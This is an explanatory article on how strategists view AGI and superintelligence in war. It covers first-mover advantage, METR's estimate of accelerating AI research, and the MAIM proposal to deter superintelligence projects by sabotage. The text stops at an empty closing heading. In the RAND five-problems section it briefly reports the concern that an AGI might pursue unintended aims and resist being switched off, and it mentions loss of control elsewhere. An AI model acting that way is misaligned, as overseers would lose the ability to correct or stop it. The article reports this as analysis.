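# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in military strategy

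## What AGI and superintelligence mean to defence planners, and why they ask about them now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Both terms come from computer science and philosophy. Strategists adopted them because a state could make thousands of copies of a machine that reasons as well as a good staff officer, which might change who wins wars and whether nuclear threats still deter rivals. Other strategists think the question is premature and would rather armies learned to use the AI they can buy today.

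### AGI, superintelligence and the AI that forces use now

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A defence planner has more use for a test of whether a system can reason well in war against an opponent who hides, lies and changes plans, because a system might meet one standard but not the other.

Near-term military AI means the systems that armed forces use or buy now, such as targeting aids, drones, cyber tools and staff assistants. A prominent American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, for following events on the battlefield and for combining intelligence from many sources.

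Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy's missile launchers. A near-term tool searches satellite and drone images for shapes that look like launchers and gives an analyst a list. People still decide that launchers are a priority, check the list, choose which targets to hit and with which aircraft, and decide what to do when the enemy parks launchers beside a hospital. An AGI could do all of this work. Given a political aim, it could draft the campaign, work out the fuel and munitions needed, estimate how the enemy would respond, and revise the plan each night as reports came in. It might also run the campaign, if commanders let it. A superintelligence would do all this far better than the best general staff, and could perhaps design new weapons.

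These categories differ in how much of the work a system can do and how well, so the line between them is less clear than the example suggests. The Pentagon's AI office, known until November 2026 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), has worked with the US command for the Indo-Pacific on a network of AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own. Its plan provides for "initial targeting agents" within the first year. The same office gives staff access to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok through GenAI.mil. Both are general-purpose models from the line of development that many forecasters expect to lead to AGI, so a ministry may one day find that it has acquired something close to AGI through an ordinary software update.

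### Deterrence, and attacking first

Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing an adversary that it isn't worth attempting. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as bombing an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a state can line its coast with mines and anti-ship missiles so that an invader expects to lose its landing force at sea.

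Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment, which works only if some weapons survive an enemy's first strike. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. States get it by hiding submarines at sea, moving launchers around on land, or owning more warheads than an attacker could destroy. A technology that could find all of a state's submarines would therefore matter a great deal, even if it were never used to attack them.

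A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent, while a preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power when no assault is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive because the reactor posed no immediate threat. Politicians blur the two terms, usually by calling preventive attacks "pre-emptive", which sounds more like self-defence. The distinction is fairly easy to apply to AGI. A strike on a data centre where a rival is training a powerful model would nearly always be preventive, because the training would not mean that an attack was imminent.

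### The official label "Super Intelligence"

The phrase "Super Intelligence" appears throughout recent American government documents, but readers should infer very little from it. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to use that name, or the letters SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

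Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever a US statute already counts as artificial intelligence. The statute covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A spam filter and the tool that spots launchers both meet that definition, and an AGI would too. The law firm Wiley adds, in its client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), that the order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations and contracts, or the legal scope of the technology. That scope could still change, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute,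 according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports the department's account that the mission stays the same and existing programmes and contracts continue. Vincent, writing from outside the department, similarly notes that the new term marks no technological milestone. The name could still be misread. In a statement reprinted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its mission is to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". That would be a startling declaration of strategy if superintelligence had its usual meaning, but under the order's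 definition it means that the Pentagon wants to use AI to be much stronger than its enemies, as it has for years.

Usage of "Super Intelligence" has not settled. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve the term for frontier models at or near real superintelligence, in which case Congress and the administration would use the same phrase for different things. For now, spelling is a rough guide to the intended meaning, since the technology industry typically writes "superintelligence" and the administration "Super Intelligence".

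An official document that mentions "Super Intelligence" therefore doesn't indicate whether anyone is planning for superintelligence. Better evidence of such planning would be an assignment that makes sense only for systems well beyond today's, such as the one given to the Pentagon's steering committee on AGI.

### Why planners ask now

Defence planners are asking about AGI and superintelligence now more because of developments inside AI companies than because of events on the battlefield. These companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. If this automated research speeds up progress, and the better models speed it up again, a country's position could change faster than its rivals can adjust. Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about this work beyond what they could learn from released products and what the companies chose to tell them.

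METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then got a closer look at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), over eleven weeks from August to October, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reproduces METR's chart of that score, which shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points before October 2025 to about 29 afterwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains several estimates that are easy to confuse.

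| METR's estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | Overall judgement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of the index score since October 2025, against its earlier growth |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth, under other ways of analysing the tests |
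| 1.4 times | The same comparison, with models from all developers included |
| Perhaps 80% | The share of the current speed-up that METR guesses is due to AI |

None of these numbers measures military usefulness. The tests mostly have clear goals and checkable answers, which are rare in war. Lorica (2026) makes the broader point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that nobody knows how far the result carries over to messier work. The 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

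The 80% matters most for strategy and has the weakest public support. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but it says that other factors probably helped in late 2025, and it presents the figure as a guess. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Outsiders must therefore take the central judgement partly on trust. (The redactions are suggestive in their own right. A company that hides its research methods for this reason evidently thinks that rivals could put them to use.)

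Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. From released models alone, one can still argue that the underlying pace has not changed. If so, a government that judges a rival's progress by the products on sale will be late to notice an acceleration.

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones, neither of which quite matches AGI or superintelligence. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. This is narrower than AGI, since such a system might be very bad at other tasks, such as moving an armoured division.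 "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. That goes beyond AGI but may fall short of superintelligence, which must beat them by a wide margin. All the forecasters on the team now think the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the knack of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about how much AI speeds up their own work gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over a short period, and the team names METR's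 report as the biggest single influence on its change of mind. If METR is wrong, much of the new forecast loses its support.

The same people's record over the year is a reason for caution, though not for dismissal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were more bullish in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even the team's most aggressive model at that point gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7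 times or more by November, yet the team later inferred a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's report. People who watch this closely were badly surprised within three months, and they could be surprised again in either direction.

Defence ministries plan over long periods, so they have reason to care about AGI even if the forecasts prove years too early. The US Navy expects its next ballistic-missile submarines to serve into the 2080s, so AGI could arrive a decade later than Lifland and colleagues expect and still fall early in the submarines' service lives. The shorter forecasts affect whether the question can wait for the next budget or the next government. The defence press covered the news in November, and the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was about superintelligent AI perhaps arriving as soon as the following year. Lifland and colleagues also think that if an American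 company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself, in which case the company that got there first might not stay ahead.

### Four positions

Strategists who take the prospect seriously fall into roughly four camps. Some hold that the first state to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals, and conclude that their own side should build it first. Others fear such a lead and want states to deter any bid for it by threatening sabotage, a scheme known as mutual assured AI malfunction. A third group would focus on getting through the transition intact, with societies and forces that can absorb shocks and leading states that hold back from the most dangerous moves. The fourth thinks states are wrong to race to invent AGI, because power will go to whoever uses AI most widely.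 The camps disagree about whether a lead in AI would last long enough, and yield enough usable force, to win a war. They also disagree about whether advanced AI could expose the submarines and launchers needed for a second strike, whether fear of falling behind could push a state into a preventive attack, and whether armed forces could keep control of the AI they had built.

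## The view that the first state to build AGI gains a decisive military advantage

Some strategists expect the first state with AGI to become so strong that no rival could resist it for long. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that belief in an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" could drive an all-out race. A first-mover advantage is a benefit a state gains by obtaining a technology first, which followers cannot quickly cancel. Most new weapons bring a modest one. For example, Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had similar ships in service within four years. Those who expect a larger advantage from AGI argue that AI could speed up its own improvement.

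### The argument, step by step

Suppose a company with 1,000 AI researchers trains a model that can do their jobs. The company can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, perhaps hundreds of thousands, at all hours. The copies look for better ways to train models, and the improved models then continue that work. A rival without such a model still depends on human researchers, who take years to train.

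A small lead could therefore grow. If the company keeps its best model for its own research, competitors get no speed-up until they train a comparable model themselves, and the leader moves further ahead in the meantime. In most industries, a follower can buy the leader's product and copy it for less than it cost to invent, but the leader in AI never has to sell its most valuable product, the automated researcher.

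The leader's government then assigns the same workforce to military problems. Cyberattack probably comes first, because software can find flaws in other software without anything having to be manufactured. New weapons would take longer. Eventually robots might build drones, missiles and more robots, so a country's industrial output would no longer depend on how many workers it had. A rival would see some of this coming, but its engineers would be designing defences against weapons the leader had already replaced, so it might give in without a fight.

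Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, illustrates this advantage with a hypothetical about interwar Germany. If German engineers had gained a century of technology in the years after 1925, and the army had then invaded Poland with stealth bombers instead of Stukas, Polish courage and generalship would have made little difference.

### Where the argument came from

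Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination, which is far more than a state needs to win a war. Whether anyone gains one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The leader may finish this transition before the runner-up starts if it takes days, but several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it takes decades. Bostrom thought that a project with such an advantage might use it to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Zweibelson uses "singleton" more narrowly, for an AI that takes charge of a society and eventually of civilisation.

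Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a forecast and a national programme in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that automated researchers might then fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. The essay's military comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology a couple of decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army in weeks and lost a few hundred soldiers. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence might, Aschenbrenner argued, produce an equally one-sided war. The essay predicted that the US government would end up running AGI development itself. (Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund built around the same forecast.)

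The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes in the Gulf War, such as poorly dug positions and missing lookouts, left the army exposed to weapons that a more skilful defender would have made less effective. If he is right, the war is evidence that a twenty-year technological lead wins easily against an enemy who also fights badly, but it is weaker evidence of what such a lead does against a competent one.

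The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it, brought this argument to Congress in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defines AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so its target is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as most people use the term. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole.

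In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, said that the United States should always assume China might turn out to be further ahead than expected, and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to say so. This is an argument for insurance, and it would apply even if China had no AGI programme. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His answer addresses who should own an AGI, but not whether any owner could control it.

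The commission reasoned about quantum computing in much the same way a year later. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) presumes that China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers, probably in secret, and warns that a first-mover advantage could have irreversible consequences. Its proposals on AI have since become more modest. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of that November's report, the commission now wants independent security assessments for some uses of Chinese models that anyone can download, and wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not take capacity that the United States needs. The idea behind the crash programme has persisted, however. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of December 2026, puts self-improving AI at the centre of the American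 debate over technology controls.

### Mitre and Predd's five national security problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the Pentagon, treat decisive advantage as one danger among several. In his Senate testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which draws on their joint paper, Mitre (2025) asked a subcommittee to imagine a leading AI company announcing that its next model will be able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers, at the touch of a button. By comparison, US Cyber Command's main operational force had about 6,000 people when it reached full strength in 2018.

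Such a workforce could produce what Mitre and Predd call a wonder weapon, a sudden and decisive capability. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back through cyberspace. The phrase echoes "splendid first strike", by which Cold War planners meant destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Mitre's version is much weaker, since a country that had lost its cyber forces could still have its missiles.

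The second problem on the list is a systemic shift in the balance of power. AGI might favour forces searching for an enemy over forces trying to hide, large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or centralised command over delegated command. The first state to build AGI may not be the one that gains from such a shift, since in Mitre's reading of military history, adopting a technology usually matters more than achieving it first.

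Mitre and Predd also worry that AGI might coach a non-expert through making a dangerous weapon such as malware, although building a weapon takes more than knowing how. An AGI might also act independently in world affairs, pursue aims its designers did not intend and resist being switched off. The remaining problem is instability, because leaders who believe a rival is about to gain a first-mover advantage may act on that belief even if it is false.

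Progress on one of these problems could make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), the research firm NSI's summary of a later talk by Mitre. A crash programme to get the wonder weapon first, for instance, would give rivals more reason to panic. In remarks that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon, let military operators experiment with AI, and plan for the possibility that China unexpectedly gets ahead. This advice would make sense if a decisive advantage were possible but nobody had yet shown how to get it.

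### A six-month lead, worked through

Arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on the speed of research and on secrecy. Suppose one country leads another by six months of AI research at today's pace. The leader's AI researchers then raise its pace to *r* times today's, while the follower continues at today's pace.

In the first case, the follower reaches the leader's starting point by its own efforts six months later and speeds up too. By then the leader has made 6 × *r* months' worth of progress, and the gap stays at that size. In the second case, the follower never speeds up, so after *t* months the gap is 6 + (*r* − 1) × *t* and keeps growing.

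Suppose the follower steals the leader's newest model and puts it to work one month later. If it has enough chips to run the model as a research workforce, it then matches the leader's pace but stays one month behind, and the gap is *r*. If it lacks the chips, its research continues at today's pace despite having the stolen model, and six months after it puts the model to work, the gap is *r* + 6 × (*r* − 1).

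| Gap, in months of research at today's pace | Leader at today's pace | Leader at 2 times | Leader at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower speeds up six months after the leader | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| Follower never speeds up (gap after a year) | 6 | 18 | 114 |
| Follower steals the model and has the chips to match the leader's pace | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Follower steals the model but lacks the chips (gap six months after first use) | 1 | 8 | 64 |

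The middle column would mean a further doubling beyond the one METR estimates for Anthropic's models. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead equals five years of research. Five years ago ChatGPT did not exist, and research was slower then. This speedup is the best reason to think that AGI might differ from battleships. Even a follower that steals the model within a month and has plenty of chips ends up ten months' worth of research behind, which is more than the original six-month lead.

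But the follower in the top row is always exactly six months behind in calendar time, however fast research goes. Faster research widens the gap in capability but doesn't make it last longer. To exploit a six-month lead, a state would have to build weapons with its better AI, deploy them and win before its rival deployed the same weapons. The lead lasts longer only if the follower can't speed up, which is why people who hold this view care so much about chips and secrecy.

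The example is crude because it assumes that the leader's pace jumps at once and stays high. A real speed-up would build gradually and might fade as the easier discoveries ran out. The leader would then slow down first, and the follower would gain on it. The figures also don't measure military power, since sixty months of AI progress might produce devastating cyber tools but barely improve a submarine.

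### Whether the follower could copy the leader

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes the most detailed recent argument that a follower could be kept behind. It holds that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. The lead would depend on computing power, because more chips allow more experiments, experiments turn up better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. In the worked example, China would be the follower who lacks the chips.

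Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would probably benefit from each of the policies it asks for: tighter controls on the chips those developers need, a law against copying its models, and official help in exporting American AI. It therefore matters which parts of its argument have independent support. The shortage of chips in China is among the better supported, since Anthropic can point to executives at Chinese companies who complain about it. The figure of 12 to 24 months is the lead Anthropic thinks policy could achieve, and it puts the present American lead at "at least several months".

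Anthropic's paper, however, also describes smuggled chips, Chinese training runs in data centres in Southeast Asia, and a US prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American service, collect its model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anthropic and the chairs both present this as a reason for stricter enforcement, but it is equally a reason to doubt that enforcement will hold, because the copying took place while the controls were in force.

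However, a follower can use distillation only on models it can access, and the leader may keep its best automated researchers in-house. To get those, the follower would have to steal the model itself or the method for training it through espionage, which companies could make much harder by improving their security. A state that expects a decisive advantage therefore has to keep its most capable models secret while thousands of people use them for research. This is difficult, and the more slowly the state turns the models into weapons, the longer it has to keep them secret.

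Zweibelson warns that if theft left China only three to six months behind, the lead might be too small to offset Chinese gains, whereas Aschenbrenner's one or two years would probably give the United States time to advance from AGI to superintelligence with less risk. How much a lead matters depends on the pace of research. By the arithmetic above, three months at ten times today's speed would produce more progress than two years at today's speed, but three months is also very little time to retrain an army.

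Anthropic's paper describes a continuing contest with no finish line, in which a rival with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them more effectively. Zweibelson goes much further, arguing that the first state to reach AGI may gain a military advantage that no nuclear or conventional arsenal could deter, and that its rivals would have no other way to regain parity. The article supports this largely with analogies and invented scenarios. In one of them, China threatens Taiwan and 80 percent of Taiwanese people suddenly lose the will to resist, apparently because of what AI has shown them on their screens. Such a scenario can alert planners to a possibility, but it doesn't help them judge how likely it is.

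### Turning AGI into power

Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, asks how a state would get from a capable machine to more power over other states. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Stokes published in August, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and proposes five mechanisms by which it could shift the balance between the United States and China:

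- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow from all this

Only one of the five is directly military, and the fourth would probably weaken the state that had built the AGI. Politics could also weaken it. If AGI made American factories far more productive but put millions of people out of work within two years, the government might be richer but less able to fight a long war. Stokes evidently takes this risk seriously, because the report recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

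Stokes warns that having AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do them at a lower cost than the alternatives. In some cases, AGI might not produce a military advantage at all. For example, it could design an excellent new submarine, but a shipyard backlog could still delay construction. Stokes also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if China's lead would not be decisive.

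Anthropic expects AI advances to become military capability much more quickly. Its paper says that a regime whose new model is better at autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms could field the improvement "in weeks, not years". All three examples are software, so this is plausible only where the drones, sensors and networks are already in place. A state with a lead of a few months would have to win mostly with cyberattacks and the hardware it already owned.

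### The premises that carry the conclusion

The claim that AI will speed up AI research gets most of the attention, but even if it is true, the follower may be only six months behind. The case for a decisive advantage depends more on two other premises. The first is that the follower cannot obtain the leader's automated researchers, or the chips to run them. The second is that the leader can turn its models into enough force to win before the follower catches up.

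Cyberattack is the usual example given to support the second premise, because it needs so little new hardware. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives reasons for doubt. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use its full capabilities. Defences built against human hackers would also hinder an AGI, which would have no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet. Air gaps have been crossed, however. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick. The record of human hackers is also weak evidence of what a million AI programmers could do if they were better than nearly all of those hackers. But defenders can use the same AI programmers. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, working with its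 model Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. The leading state would have the best chance if it attacked before its rival had comparable help, though it could not test the full attack in advance without revealing it.

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a useful historical check on this view. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. Washington had roughly fifty atomic bombs in the summer of 1948, doubted that they would be enough to defeat the Soviet army, and did not want another world war. Proponents can fairly reply that AGI would offer more force and more kinds of it, including ways to disable an army without killing many people. But AGI might not make a government more willing to start a war against a nuclear power. An undated OpenAI paper on international security also suggests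 the early Cold War as perhaps the closest parallel, and it stresses that AI's effect on geopolitics is very uncertain.

Another problem with the argument is that companies, not governments, are building AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and that a laboratory with superintelligence could itself launch cyberattacks or wield political influence. It cites the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 as an example of the unsettled relationship between laboratories and governments. A government that spent three months negotiating for access to an AGI, or taking over the company that owned it, would lose half of a six-month lead.

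## The proposal to deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

If superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, the others have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this incentive into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

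Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals won't accept one state's monopoly on superintelligence. Suppose Russia learns that an American company is about to build such a system. Washington could use it against Russia if the company keeps control, and it could endanger everyone if the company doesn't. An American promise to use the system peacefully wouldn't help much, because nobody could hold Washington to it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes how the major AI powers stand towards each other, whether or not any has adopted it as policy. They want to make the sabotage predictable enough to deter projects without starting a war.

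### From espionage to missile strikes

A state worried about a rival's project would first spy on it to learn what to target, and could then turn to covert sabotage. An insider or a hacker might tamper with the training data, for example, so that a very expensive training run produced a mediocre model and the company never learned why. Next, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. If that failed, it could attack the data centre physically, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. It could escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

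The paper says it does not advocate attacks, and most of its advice is about keeping them small. It recommends that rivals discuss possible acts of sabotage in advance, so that neither mistakes a minor cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and developing inspections that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots.

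Two other policies accompany deterrence. Nonproliferation, aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, would have governments track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, and companies protect their models from theft. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan. MAIM therefore allows AI development to continue, since only a bid for sole control of superintelligence is supposed to provoke an attack. Both policies can conflict with deterrence. A country that makes its own chips is harder to sabotage by cutting off its supplies, and security that keeps terrorists away from a model also hinders foreign intelligence services.

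### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The proposal's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two arrangements differ in nearly every detail. Under MAD, neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
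| When a state carries out its threat | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What stays vulnerable | Cities | Data centres, chip supplies and power plants |
| How a state knows the act has occurred | Radar, satellites and nuclear explosions | Intelligence about research inside a company |
| Cost to the offender | The destruction of its society | The delay or loss of a programme, and perhaps a war |
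| How long the arrangement must hold | Indefinitely | Some years, until states agree on something easier to verify |

Of the differences between MAD and MAIM, timing has the largest effect on stability. Under MAD, a leader who saw a doubtful radar warning could wait, because the missiles safe in submarines could still retaliate the next day. Under MAIM, a leader who waits for better evidence may lose the last chance to act, so doubt becomes a reason to attack. The political scientist Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. He says MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing policy.

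Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching device. They write that sabotage under MAIM is not retaliation, so it doesn't need the secure second strike that nuclear deterrence needs. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects MAIM to match MAD, but it doesn't remove the pressure to act early.

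MAIM requires that rivals can see the project and that both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack. The attack must then delay the project long enough to matter, and the victim must limit its retaliation.

### Seeing the project

Satellites can easily find the largest data centres, which cover huge sites and need their own power supplies, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which matched much more expensive American systems closely enough to surprise senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

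Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American spies noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and China retaliates. In the opposite case, the spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it. Spying could make matters worse too, since an agent sent to assess a rival's progress could also steal its method.

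METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of how hard this would be. Even with the company's cooperation, its staff could give only a rough estimate of the speed-up. A foreign intelligence service would have to reach a judgement without permission, and its government might go to war over it. (The spies might at least get to read what Anthropic redacted.)

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They add that a state threatened with sabotage would have a reason to let inspectors in. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but a policy of sabotage makes the consequences of each wrong estimate worse. Much therefore depends on the inspections, which states would have to agree on while each suspected the other of planning an attack.

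### Agreeing on a red line

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published the same month as the MAIM paper, objected that states would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Because the dangerous moment would be so hard to identify, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

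Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the original paper does give a threshold, "intelligence recursion", by which they mean "fully autonomous AI research and development". A rival would have grounds to intervene if it found a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AIs without human involvement. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

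The example of the grid is of limited help because everyone would notice a blackout across the eastern United States, and the attacker would know that it had done something very serious. Recursion would happen inside a company, probably by degrees. METR guesses that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, but people still direct the research. If they later only approve the AI's proposals, the company could truthfully say that its research is not fully autonomous, though a Chinese analyst might reasonably disagree.

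David Abecassis, another critic, fears that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, it would take months to years. If those projections are wrong, they propose that states agree on earlier thresholds and enforce them through inspections. An earlier threshold would leave more time to respond, but it would also forbid research closer to what companies do now, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

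### Delaying the project for long enough

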